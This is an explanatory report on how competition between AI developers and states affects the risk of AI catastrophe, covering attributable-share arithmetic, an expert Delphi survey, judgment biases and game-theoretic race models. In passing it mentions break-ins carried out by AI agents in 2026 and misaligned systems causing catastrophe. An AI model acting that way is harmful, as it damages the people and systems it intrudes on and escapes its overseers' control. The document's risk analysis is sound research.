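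The short formula for attributable share can give shares that add up to too much. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The formula gives shares of 17% and 38%, a total of 54%, although removing both exposures would prevent only 44% of cases. This happens because the formula, used for one exposure at a time, treats everyone else as unexposed. Dividing the cases that each exposure causes by all the cases gives 11% and 33%, which add up correctly. Shares that add up to more than their combined share can therefore result from this error in the denominator as well as from factors that work together.

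Shares that add up to more than 100% are harmless as long as nobody treats them as parts of a single total. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes it as an advantage that diseases with several causes can be prevented in several ways. If an accident needs both a race and a weak culture, a government that can't stop the race can still try to improve the culture.

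### Risk assessments for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the established method for estimating the risk of rare disasters in industries such as nuclear power. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that analysts look for as many credible accident scenarios as they can, break each into steps and assign probabilities to the steps. Several groups have begun to adapt the method to AI, and their versions differ in how far they can account for competition.

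*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for assessing one AI system at a time. Assessors work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the access and tools it has, and the parts of society it could harm. None of these is about competition between developers, but an assessor could record the expected level of competition among the assumptions that the workbook requires for each scenario. This would prevent the silent assumption described above.

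Wisakanto and colleagues let their categories overlap so that assessors miss fewer dangers. Adding the results would therefore cause double counting, but they report the highest risk level instead. In the invented example, with both catastrophes equally severe, their approach would report the 5.2% from misalignment, and a race row of 3.9% wouldn't change that. However, the maximum doesn't reflect how risks accumulate, and 5.2% is well below the true total of 7.85%. A system with ten separate routes to disaster would get the same score as a system with one, if the worst route was equally bad.

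Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to break a scenario into a chain, such as the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows. A race could affect more than one link, for example by bringing the capability sooner and weakening the safeguards. They tell assessors to consider such dependencies and suggest Bayesian networks for groups of related scenarios.

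Models that directly include competition come from economics and finance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two states that compete to deploy AGI. Each weighs the chance of winning against the chance that deploying too early will cause a catastrophe. Because the states choose when to deploy, the model derives the level of risk from their competition instead of assuming it.

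Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar idea numerically for three companies. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. The danger in any month rises with the AI's capability and the pace of progress and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment, so the race counts as something that changes this risk by speeding the companies up, rather than as a separate risk.

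Gan adds up the monthly danger, or hazard, which is valid for hazards but not for probabilities. Gan then converts the sum H to a probability with the formula P = 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

When companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows how much the risk falls under each alternative, and the attributable share calculated from Gan's results.

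| Alternative to the three-company race | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the 75% that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule sets the same research effort for all three | 6% | 92% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the commercial prize | 12% | 84% |
| A common rule that may add no more than 12 months | 47% | 37% |
| Only two companies race | 53% | 29% |
| One company slows down alone, to the pace of the common rule | 57% | 24% |

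The attributable share of the race is therefore anywhere between 24% and 92%, depending on what takes its place.

Gan also divides the effect of competition into two parts, which gives a published AI example of shares that add up to more than 100%. The first part is the contest, in which a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. The second is that each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, although a catastrophe would ruin all three. Removing only the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing only the second part lowers the risk to 33%, which closes about 61% of the gap. The shares total 152% because racing at full speed requires both parts.

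Gan averages over the two possible orders of removal so that the shares add up to 100%. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first and 39% if it is done second, so the contest's average share is 65%, which leaves 35% for the other part. The average is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict a policy's effect. In the model, a government that removed only the contest would close 91% of the gap, not 65%.

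The model also shows that assuming a fixed pace of competition can overstate the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept their current pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model, companies respond to the lower danger by putting more computing power into capabilities, so the risk falls only to 66%.

These figures depend on assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at an assumed speed. The model therefore explains how competition could produce such a race but can't show that one will happen. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%.

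The most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and in Gan's model racing would lower the risk.

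## What happens when experts estimate the risk from a list that includes competition?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do over the next five years. One of the 24 was competition between developers or states, so the experts had to give a numerical estimate of its harm as if it were a risk like the others.

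The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competition, 163 in lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm.

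The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which calls competition "competitive dynamics". The definition the experts read describes an AI race between developers or "state-like actors", "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This is close to the definition of a risk factor, since the harm would come from the unsafe systems. Another entry, "governance failure", covers regulation and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. No entry covers weak safety culture inside a developer, so the study has no figure for organizational failure.

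### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The points an expert put on the catastrophic level were their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by September 2030.

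This threshold is far lower than Ord's for an existential catastrophe. Some experts thought AI had already crossed the financial part. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall.

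The experts estimated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices without new AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The ratings

Competition came out among the five most severe risks under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
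|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Governance failure got 14% under business as usual. Misalignment got about 17%, falling to 9% with mitigations.

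The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap so much that the order of the five risks means little. Competition has the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a lower chance of catastrophe, so harms short of a catastrophe contribute more to its average severity.

With mitigations, the estimate for competition fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment fell by between 43% and 47%. Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some risks fell further than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a risk that starts higher may have further to fall. The last reason doesn't explain why competition fell proportionally more than dangerous capabilities, which started higher. One expert thought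 developers could do "very easy things" to make a race less intense, such as setting up a jointly owned insurance company through which they would police one another. The expert was less sure about rivalry between states.

The fall of nearly 10 points doesn't show how much risk ending the race would remove. The mitigations scenario applies to every risk at once, so less racing may also explain part of the fall for misalignment or dangerous capabilities. The survey also didn't specify the mitigations, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have imagined different ones.

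The size of the estimates also calls for caution, because the participants study AI risk but don't necessarily have a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people who do have such a record. In forecasting tournaments, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 has ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although the threshold for a catastrophe was much stricter, in one case 800 million deaths.

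Experts may also worry most about their own subject. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, the leading choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), large-scale disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Competition wasn't among them. Specialists in competition may have rated it too highly, or the wider group may have seen it as a cause and picked the harms it leads to.

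### What the experts thought they were rating

The written comments suggest that experts understood the question about competition in different ways. Saeri and colleagues published up to five excerpts for each risk, chosen partly because they were representative, so the excerpts show which views existed but not how many experts held them.

One expert revised their ratings for competition after deciding that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Their examples were cutting corners on safety, pressure to deploy, and unwise attempts to build AI that improves itself. Such a catastrophe would also fit under misalignment or dangerous capabilities, so the expert was estimating something like the chance of any catastrophe that a race contributes to.

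Others applied the same reasoning to more ordinary harm. One expected companies to release models they privately knew were likely to do damage, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. Another cited a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and considered competition a major factor because it encourages developers to keep users engaged.

None of the published comments on competition describes a catastrophe that would clearly happen without misuse, misalignment or accident. The closest is a remark that competitive pressure might worsen geopolitical tensions, "or vice versa". This could include a preventive war over AI, but the expert doesn't mention one.

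For other entries on the list, some experts did the opposite and left out anything that another entry already covered. One didn't consider a lack of transparency a risk to society "in itself" and rated it low because other entries better captured its effects. Another described interactions among AI agents as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. But an expert who called governance failure a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment gave it a 40% chance of catastrophe.

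Two people who agree on how likely every outcome is could therefore give very different ratings. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that a race leads to the release of a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe. One writes 20% under competition because the race led to the release. The other writes 0% under competition and 20% under misalignment because the system did the damage. Their average for competition is 10%, which neither believes under either interpretation. The published 16.6% may be an average of this kind.

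Experts also cited competition when explaining their ratings of other risks. On misalignment, one wrote that governments and regulators bear much of the responsibility because only they can efficiently defuse a race. Another expected competitive pressure to undermine measures against discrimination, and a third feared that companies rushing to deploy models would ignore rare cases in which the models fail. If these experts included the effects of racing in their estimates, much of the risk under "competitive dynamics" also appears under other entries.

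One comment describes competition as "upstream" of many of the risks on the list, almost the same word people use for Critch and Krueger's second tier. The survey had no way to record that relation. It used the same five-level scale for an upstream condition and its results.

### Why the 24 estimates don't give a total

Saeri and colleagues don't add up their 24 estimates, but the sum would be very large. The calculations below don't come from the study, and they treat the averages as one person's estimates, although a different panel rated each risk.

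The five risks in the table add up to 89.9%. Another 13 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and the remaining six had at least 5%. The sum is therefore at least

89.9% + 13 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 249.9%,

or about 250%.

A sum above 100% isn't necessarily an error, since several catastrophes could happen within five years. The sum is the expected number of entries under which a catastrophe would occur, here about 2.5 out of 24. If each catastrophe could belong to only one entry, the experts would be expecting at least two or three separate catastrophes by 2030, but if the entries overlap, they might be expecting only one that fits several of them. For example, a single catastrophe would fit four entries if weak regulation allowed a race, the race led a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and terrorists used the model to make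 a weapon.

The chance of at least one catastrophe is even less certain. It can't be below 21.5%, the highest single estimate. It would be exactly 21.5% if all the other catastrophes happened only in futures that also contained one from dangerous capabilities. At the other extreme, the estimates are large enough to cover every possible future, so the chance could be 100%. If all the risks were independent, it would be at least

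1 − (0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872 × 0.9¹³ × 0.95⁶) = 93%.

The entries are unlikely to be independent, because competition could affect many of them together. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of an unrestrained race, and that each of 24 catastrophes has a 60% chance of happening if there is a race and no chance otherwise. Each entry then has a 12% chance, and the sum is 288%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 20%, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 95%.

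For the same reason, nobody can tell how much the competition entry adds to the total. It adds nothing if every catastrophe under competition also fits another entry, and the full 16.6 percentage points if none ever coincides with a catastrophe under another entry. If the entries were independent, removing competition would lower the minimum chance of at least one catastrophe only from about 93% to about 92%, because the other 23 entries already make one so likely.

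Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer from their results that at least one catastrophe is highly probable. They say they didn't assess this joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. But the warning is in a footnote, and the abstract gives only the number of risks above 10%.

Their descriptions of the list also conflict. In the supplement, they say the taxonomy was designed to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", and that this mattered because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. In the main text, they say that the entry for dangerous capabilities overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks, and that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could belong in both. They add that the repository's compilers put each documented risk under the most relevant entry without treating the entries as mutually exclusive.

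The second account fits the survey better. The compilers could give each written description of a risk one label, even if it fit several. But the experts were estimating the chance of future events, and they had no rule for which entry to use for a rushed release of a misaligned system.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the experts' ratings with the risks and sectors that US federal documents cover, to find places where experts are worried but the government has done little. Overlap between entries causes fewer problems here because the ratings aren't added together. But including a condition in the list still causes difficulties. Under the paper's scoring rules, a document that sets up a system of governance doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it explicitly describes how that system might fail. If the same logic applied to competition,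 a law that required every developer to run the same safety tests might slow a race without counting as a response to competition.

### How the list itself can change the answers

The choice of entries affects how to interpret the estimates, and it may also change the estimates people give. Psychologists have studied this second effect since the 1970s.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw the tree with three branches missing.

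The missing causes were still possible, so the second group should have moved those cases to "all other problems". For example, if the first group put 40 cases under the three missing branches and 5 under "all other problems", the second group should have put 45 under "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. The mechanics might have been expected to do better, since they presumably knew about batteries and ignitions whether or not the tree mentioned them.

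Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of causes they aren't shown (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). All three could affect an expert who uses a list of AI risks. Ambiguity is a particular concern with competition, since a rushed release could plausibly fit in several places on the list.

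Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Adding detail without splitting a branch had only small effects. A list with separate entries for misalignment and competition may split what another list would treat as one kind of catastrophe. Experts may then give the two entries a higher combined estimate than they would have given the single one.

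In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of such effects, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

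In the theory, each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If H is one possibility and A is the alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support. Suppose an expert's support for "an AI catastrophe" is 20 and their support for "no AI catastrophe" is 80. They judge the probability of a catastrophe to be 20%. Now someone asks them about "a catastrophe from misuse, misalignment, competition or anything else". The longer description brings more examples to mind and its support rises to 30. The judged probability becomes 30 / 110, or 27%, although the expert has learned nothing new.

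The effect also works in the other direction. If the question had instead listed several ways the world could avoid a catastrophe, support for the alternative might have risen from 80 to 120, and the judged probability of catastrophe would have been 20 / 140, or 14%. A questionnaire that lists 24 ways for things to go wrong and none for them to go right may therefore raise the estimates.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether estimates add up to more than 100% because people reasonably take a detailed question as a hint that the details matter. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number, which gives no hint about family size, and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

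Tversky and Koehler call judgments *subadditive* when the probabilities assigned to the parts add up to more than the probability assigned to the whole. According to *Support Theory*, the effect is stronger when the same evidence fits several possibilities. For example, news that a company had cut short its safety tests would make catastrophes from competition, governance failure and misalignment all seem more likely. An expert who had just read the news might raise each of the three estimates by the full amount instead of dividing the increase among them.

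In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found subadditive judgments in some cases and superadditive ones in others, where the probabilities of the parts added up to less than the probability of the whole. An analyst therefore can't correct the 16.6% by subtracting a standard amount.

The sum of 250% doesn't show that the Delphi experts made this error, because their entries overlap and more than one catastrophe could happen. Checking for the error would require the same experts' estimates for AI catastrophes as a whole, which the survey didn't include.

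A related effect, *partition dependence*, occurs when the probability someone gives to an outcome depends on how a question divides up the possibilities. This could happen if people who are unsure start from an equal split and adjust it too little. Suppose someone has to divide 100% of AI catastrophes among misuse, misalignment and accidents. An equal split gives each 33%. If the list also includes races and organizational failure, each entry starts at 20%, so the two additions get 40% between them before the person has considered any evidence.

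The Delphi study avoided this problem across its 24 risks because experts rated each one separately and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100%. But for each risk, experts had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, and an equal split would put 20 points on catastrophe. An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2%, but moved a quarter of the way towards an equal split, would report 6.5%. This could help explain why every risk got at least 5%, even with mitigations. It can't fully explain the ratings for competition, because an equal split gives an average severity of 3.0 and the experts gave 3.49. Saeri and colleagues didn't test for this effect, though they do say that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

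These experiments suggest problems with both listing competition separately and leaving it off. Listing it may increase the total risk estimate, since people give extra weight to possibilities they see spelled out. If it is left off, experts may forget about it when they estimate misalignment and misuse, as the mechanics neglected the missing branches. Experts in the Delphi study may have overlooked organizational failure in the same way, since nothing on the list reminded them of managers who ignore warnings.

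### A question that would measure competition as a factor

A survey could avoid this choice by including competition in the question and leaving it off the list of risks. Each expert would answer two questions:

1. What is the chance of at least one AI catastrophe in the next five years if developers and states keep competing as they do now?
2. What would that chance be if the leading developers and their governments made a binding agreement that removed the pressure to hurry?

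The difference between the two answers is the risk that the agreement would remove. If an expert answered 30% and 18%, the agreement would remove 12 percentage points. Competition's attributable share would then be 40% (12/30), assuming competition would certainly continue without the agreement. If it might end anyway, the expert would also have to estimate how likely that is.

The second question has to specify what replaces the race because, as in Gan's model, the attributable share depends heavily on the replacement. With a vague phrase like "without a race", each expert could choose a different one. The replacement also has to be something people do. Otherwise, experts might lower their estimates merely because the end of a race suggests that AI is less powerful than expected.

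Asking about the total means no one has to add up overlapping entries. It also keeps the survey short, which matters because the Delphi experts already had to rate risks under two scenarios and then judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible. A longer version could ask both questions separately about misuse, misalignment and accidents to find out where competition does the most harm.

To estimate the residual risk of a race, experts would have to answer the same two questions assuming that nobody misused AI, no AI system was misaligned and no accident happened. Their answers would be more speculative, but they would all be estimating the same thing, unlike when they rated "competitive dynamics".

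The researchers could also measure the list's effect directly by showing a random half of the experts a list of risks that includes competition and the other half the same list without it, then asking everyone for the total chance of an AI catastrophe. A large enough difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the extra entry had changed their estimates. It might also help to ask in how many of 100 possible futures a catastrophe would happen, since Tversky and Koehler found that judgments of frequency were less subadditive than judgments of probability.

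## How much does racing raise the risk?

Anyone who records a race as a risk factor has to say how much it raises the risk. Without a survey like the one just described, the evidence comes from mathematical models of races and from what developers and states have done under competitive pressure.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

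A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that gives up all its precautions gains one point, which is usually less than the gap between teams.

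Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Both teams start with safety of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Its AI works 80% of the time, so its chance of winning with a working AI rises by 0.8 points. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to fail, which lowers that chance by half a point. The team still gains overall, so it cuts safety. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both continue until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

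With n teams, the same reasoning gives

s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a larger μ raises it.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, because a strong team will probably win even if it is careful. A team's safety is then c / (e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team's capability is public, safety depends on how far the leader is ahead. Suppose enmity is 0.5, so each team values a rival's success half as much as its own, and the leader's capability is 0.3 above the second team's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, it succeeds 60% of the time, which is worth 0.3 to the second team. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would also be worth about 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by competing. If the leader were any more careful,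 the second team would overtake it. The leader therefore sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
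| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams can remove the risk or lower it by only 11 points, depending on what they know about capabilities. In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and describe knowledge of capabilities as an information hazard.

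Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These percentages don't estimate the effect of a real race, because the model assumes that complete safety is always possible and removes all the danger. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so every disaster is due to the race, and the race's attributable share is 100% by assumption. If even the most careful team had a 30% chance of disaster, the two teams in the first row would face a 65% chance when they have no knowledge of capabilities, and the race's share would fall to 54%. The model helps explain when a race is worse, but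 the size of the effect depends on a background risk that nobody knows.

### Luck, secrecy and two missile programmes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. Their model adds a number m, called *decisiveness*, that sets how much a small lead improves the odds. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 99% if m is 50.

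If decisiveness is close to zero, both states choose complete safety, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances. In most of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine, the risk rises with decisiveness. They expect races to be less decisive early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it became more secretive and less patient about safety.

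Luck also changes the conclusion about how information affects risk. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little reason to gamble, or that they are close, in which case both cut corners. In one simulated race between bitter rivals, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. A rule that made developers publish their capabilities could therefore make a race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end.

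Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the hurry. But after learning it was ahead, America went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't explain the whole build-up.

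The Manhattan Project raises a similar problem. Some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and fear of a German bomb was one reason the government pressed ahead. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. Some of the risk in a race may come from secrecy, momentum or officials' ambitions, and would remain if the race ended. The historical cases fit the model reasonably well, but its makers picked them to illustrate it, and four or five cases can't show how much of the danger came from competition.

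In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause the disaster. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is closer to AI development, since a company can release a dangerous system without finishing first.

### Safety research that backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a race isn't always less dangerous when AI is easier to make safe. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster hurts both states, and each would rather lose the race than suffer one.

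In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, a state has a 25% chance of learning something new in each period, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states immediately deploy the best they have. If it has more than about a 20% chance, they can settle on waiting while one of them is ahead and deploying only the weaker version if the other catches up.

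Their rules imply an overall chance of disaster of about 4% when the powerful version has a 22% chance of causing one. If safety research cuts the 22% to 16%, the overall chance rises to about 17%, roughly four times as high, because the states stop waiting and use the powerful version. Economists call this response *risk compensation*. The companies in Gan's model show a milder form of it, which cancels only part of the benefit of the safety research.

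Safety research stops backfiring once states are using the most powerful version of the technology anyway, because each further safety improvement then lowers the overall risk. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are willing to use a more dangerous technology, so safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals who are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so a real race with the same incentives could be more dangerous.

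*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In the earlier model, a narrow lead is always more dangerous than a wide one when capabilities are public. The later paper's abstract describes a similar pattern for moderate rivals, since the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and strongly hostile laggard may use it while still behind, because waiting would probably mean losing. If that laggard catches up, it can take more care, and the shared risk falls. Helping the second-placed state could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the two states fear each other.

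A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides prefer it to the race. But when the prize for winning is very large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

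### When competition does little harm

Competitors in some races have good reasons to be careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever behaviour seems most profitable. Careful developers work at normal speed and pay for precautions. Careless ones work s times as fast but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their winnings.

If the final prize is large and close, two thresholds matter:

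- Everyone does better if all are careful when p > 1 − 1/s.
- Careful behaviour spreads without regulation when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. A group of careless developers then earns 1.5 × (1 − p) for every 1 that careful developers earn, so carelessness leaves the group worse off once p is above 33%. An individual can still gain from it, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it. Careful behaviour spreads only when p is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers race carelessly even though they would all be better off if they were all careful.

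Han and colleagues calculate that when p is below 33%, carelessness benefits the developers as a group, because the prize arrives sooner. They call this an innovation zone. They measure welfare as the competitors' average payoff, which makes sense for a race to build a better product. A catastrophe that killed people outside the race would do far more harm than the loss of the competitors' winnings, so caution would become worthwhile at a much lower p.

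The length of the race also matters, because when the final prize is far away, developers earn most of their money before reaching it, and a careless one has more to lose. With s at 1.5 and p at 60%, careless developers dominate short races, while careful ones dominate long races. This suggests that competition between AI companies could be fairly harmless for years and become dangerous when they start to believe the prize is near.

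The prospect of a worse disaster does not slow the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because the size of the disaster cancels out when each state compares acting first with letting its rival act first. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and your own system carries the same risk. Your expected loss from catastrophe is then the same whoever deploys. This holds whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone. The only difference is who gets the prize, so you deploy first.

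The argument assumes that waiting doesn't change the danger. If waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarizes, two companies keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. Gan also describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed, even if total resources stay the same.

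In all of these models, hostile competitors racing for a large, nearby prize have a reason to cut corners. The models differ on whether more information, a closer contest or better safety research would help. An analyst can't apply one multiplier to every race, since the same change may raise the risk in one race and lower it in another.

### What developers have done

The companies' conduct gives some evidence that competition affects safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to align very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies that year, and according to *Strategic Preemption*, they complained that commercial release deadlines were taking priority over safety. A race could explain these complaints, but so could managers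 who would have wanted revenue even without a rival.

Written policies link safety to competitors more directly. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge for cases where the company does not have a significant lead. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust to what its rivals do.

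Anthropic's change closely resembles the equilibrium in which capabilities are public. In that model, a developer with a large lead can be completely safe without losing the race, while one with a rival just behind it can't. The policy is better evidence that competition influences safety decisions than the resignations are, because the company has made its promise depend on its position in the race. But the policy doesn't show how often the company will continue when it would otherwise have paused, or how dangerous the system will be if it does.

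Other events in 2026 suggest that competition doesn't always keep developers from slowing down. After the break-ins by AI agents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. They had strong competitors close behind, so the simplest models of a race between bitter rivals would not predict this restraint. One explanation, from Han and colleagues' model, is that a developer may hold back when a reckless release would probably damage the developer itself. The break-ins had made such damage easier to imagine.

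Competition may have affected the companies even though they paused. Without rivals, they might have stopped sooner or for longer, or run fewer risky tests. The pauses also don't show how a company would behave if its models seemed safe in tests but were dangerous in a way nobody had noticed. Without a visible accident to give it a reason to stop, the company would still be under pressure to continue.

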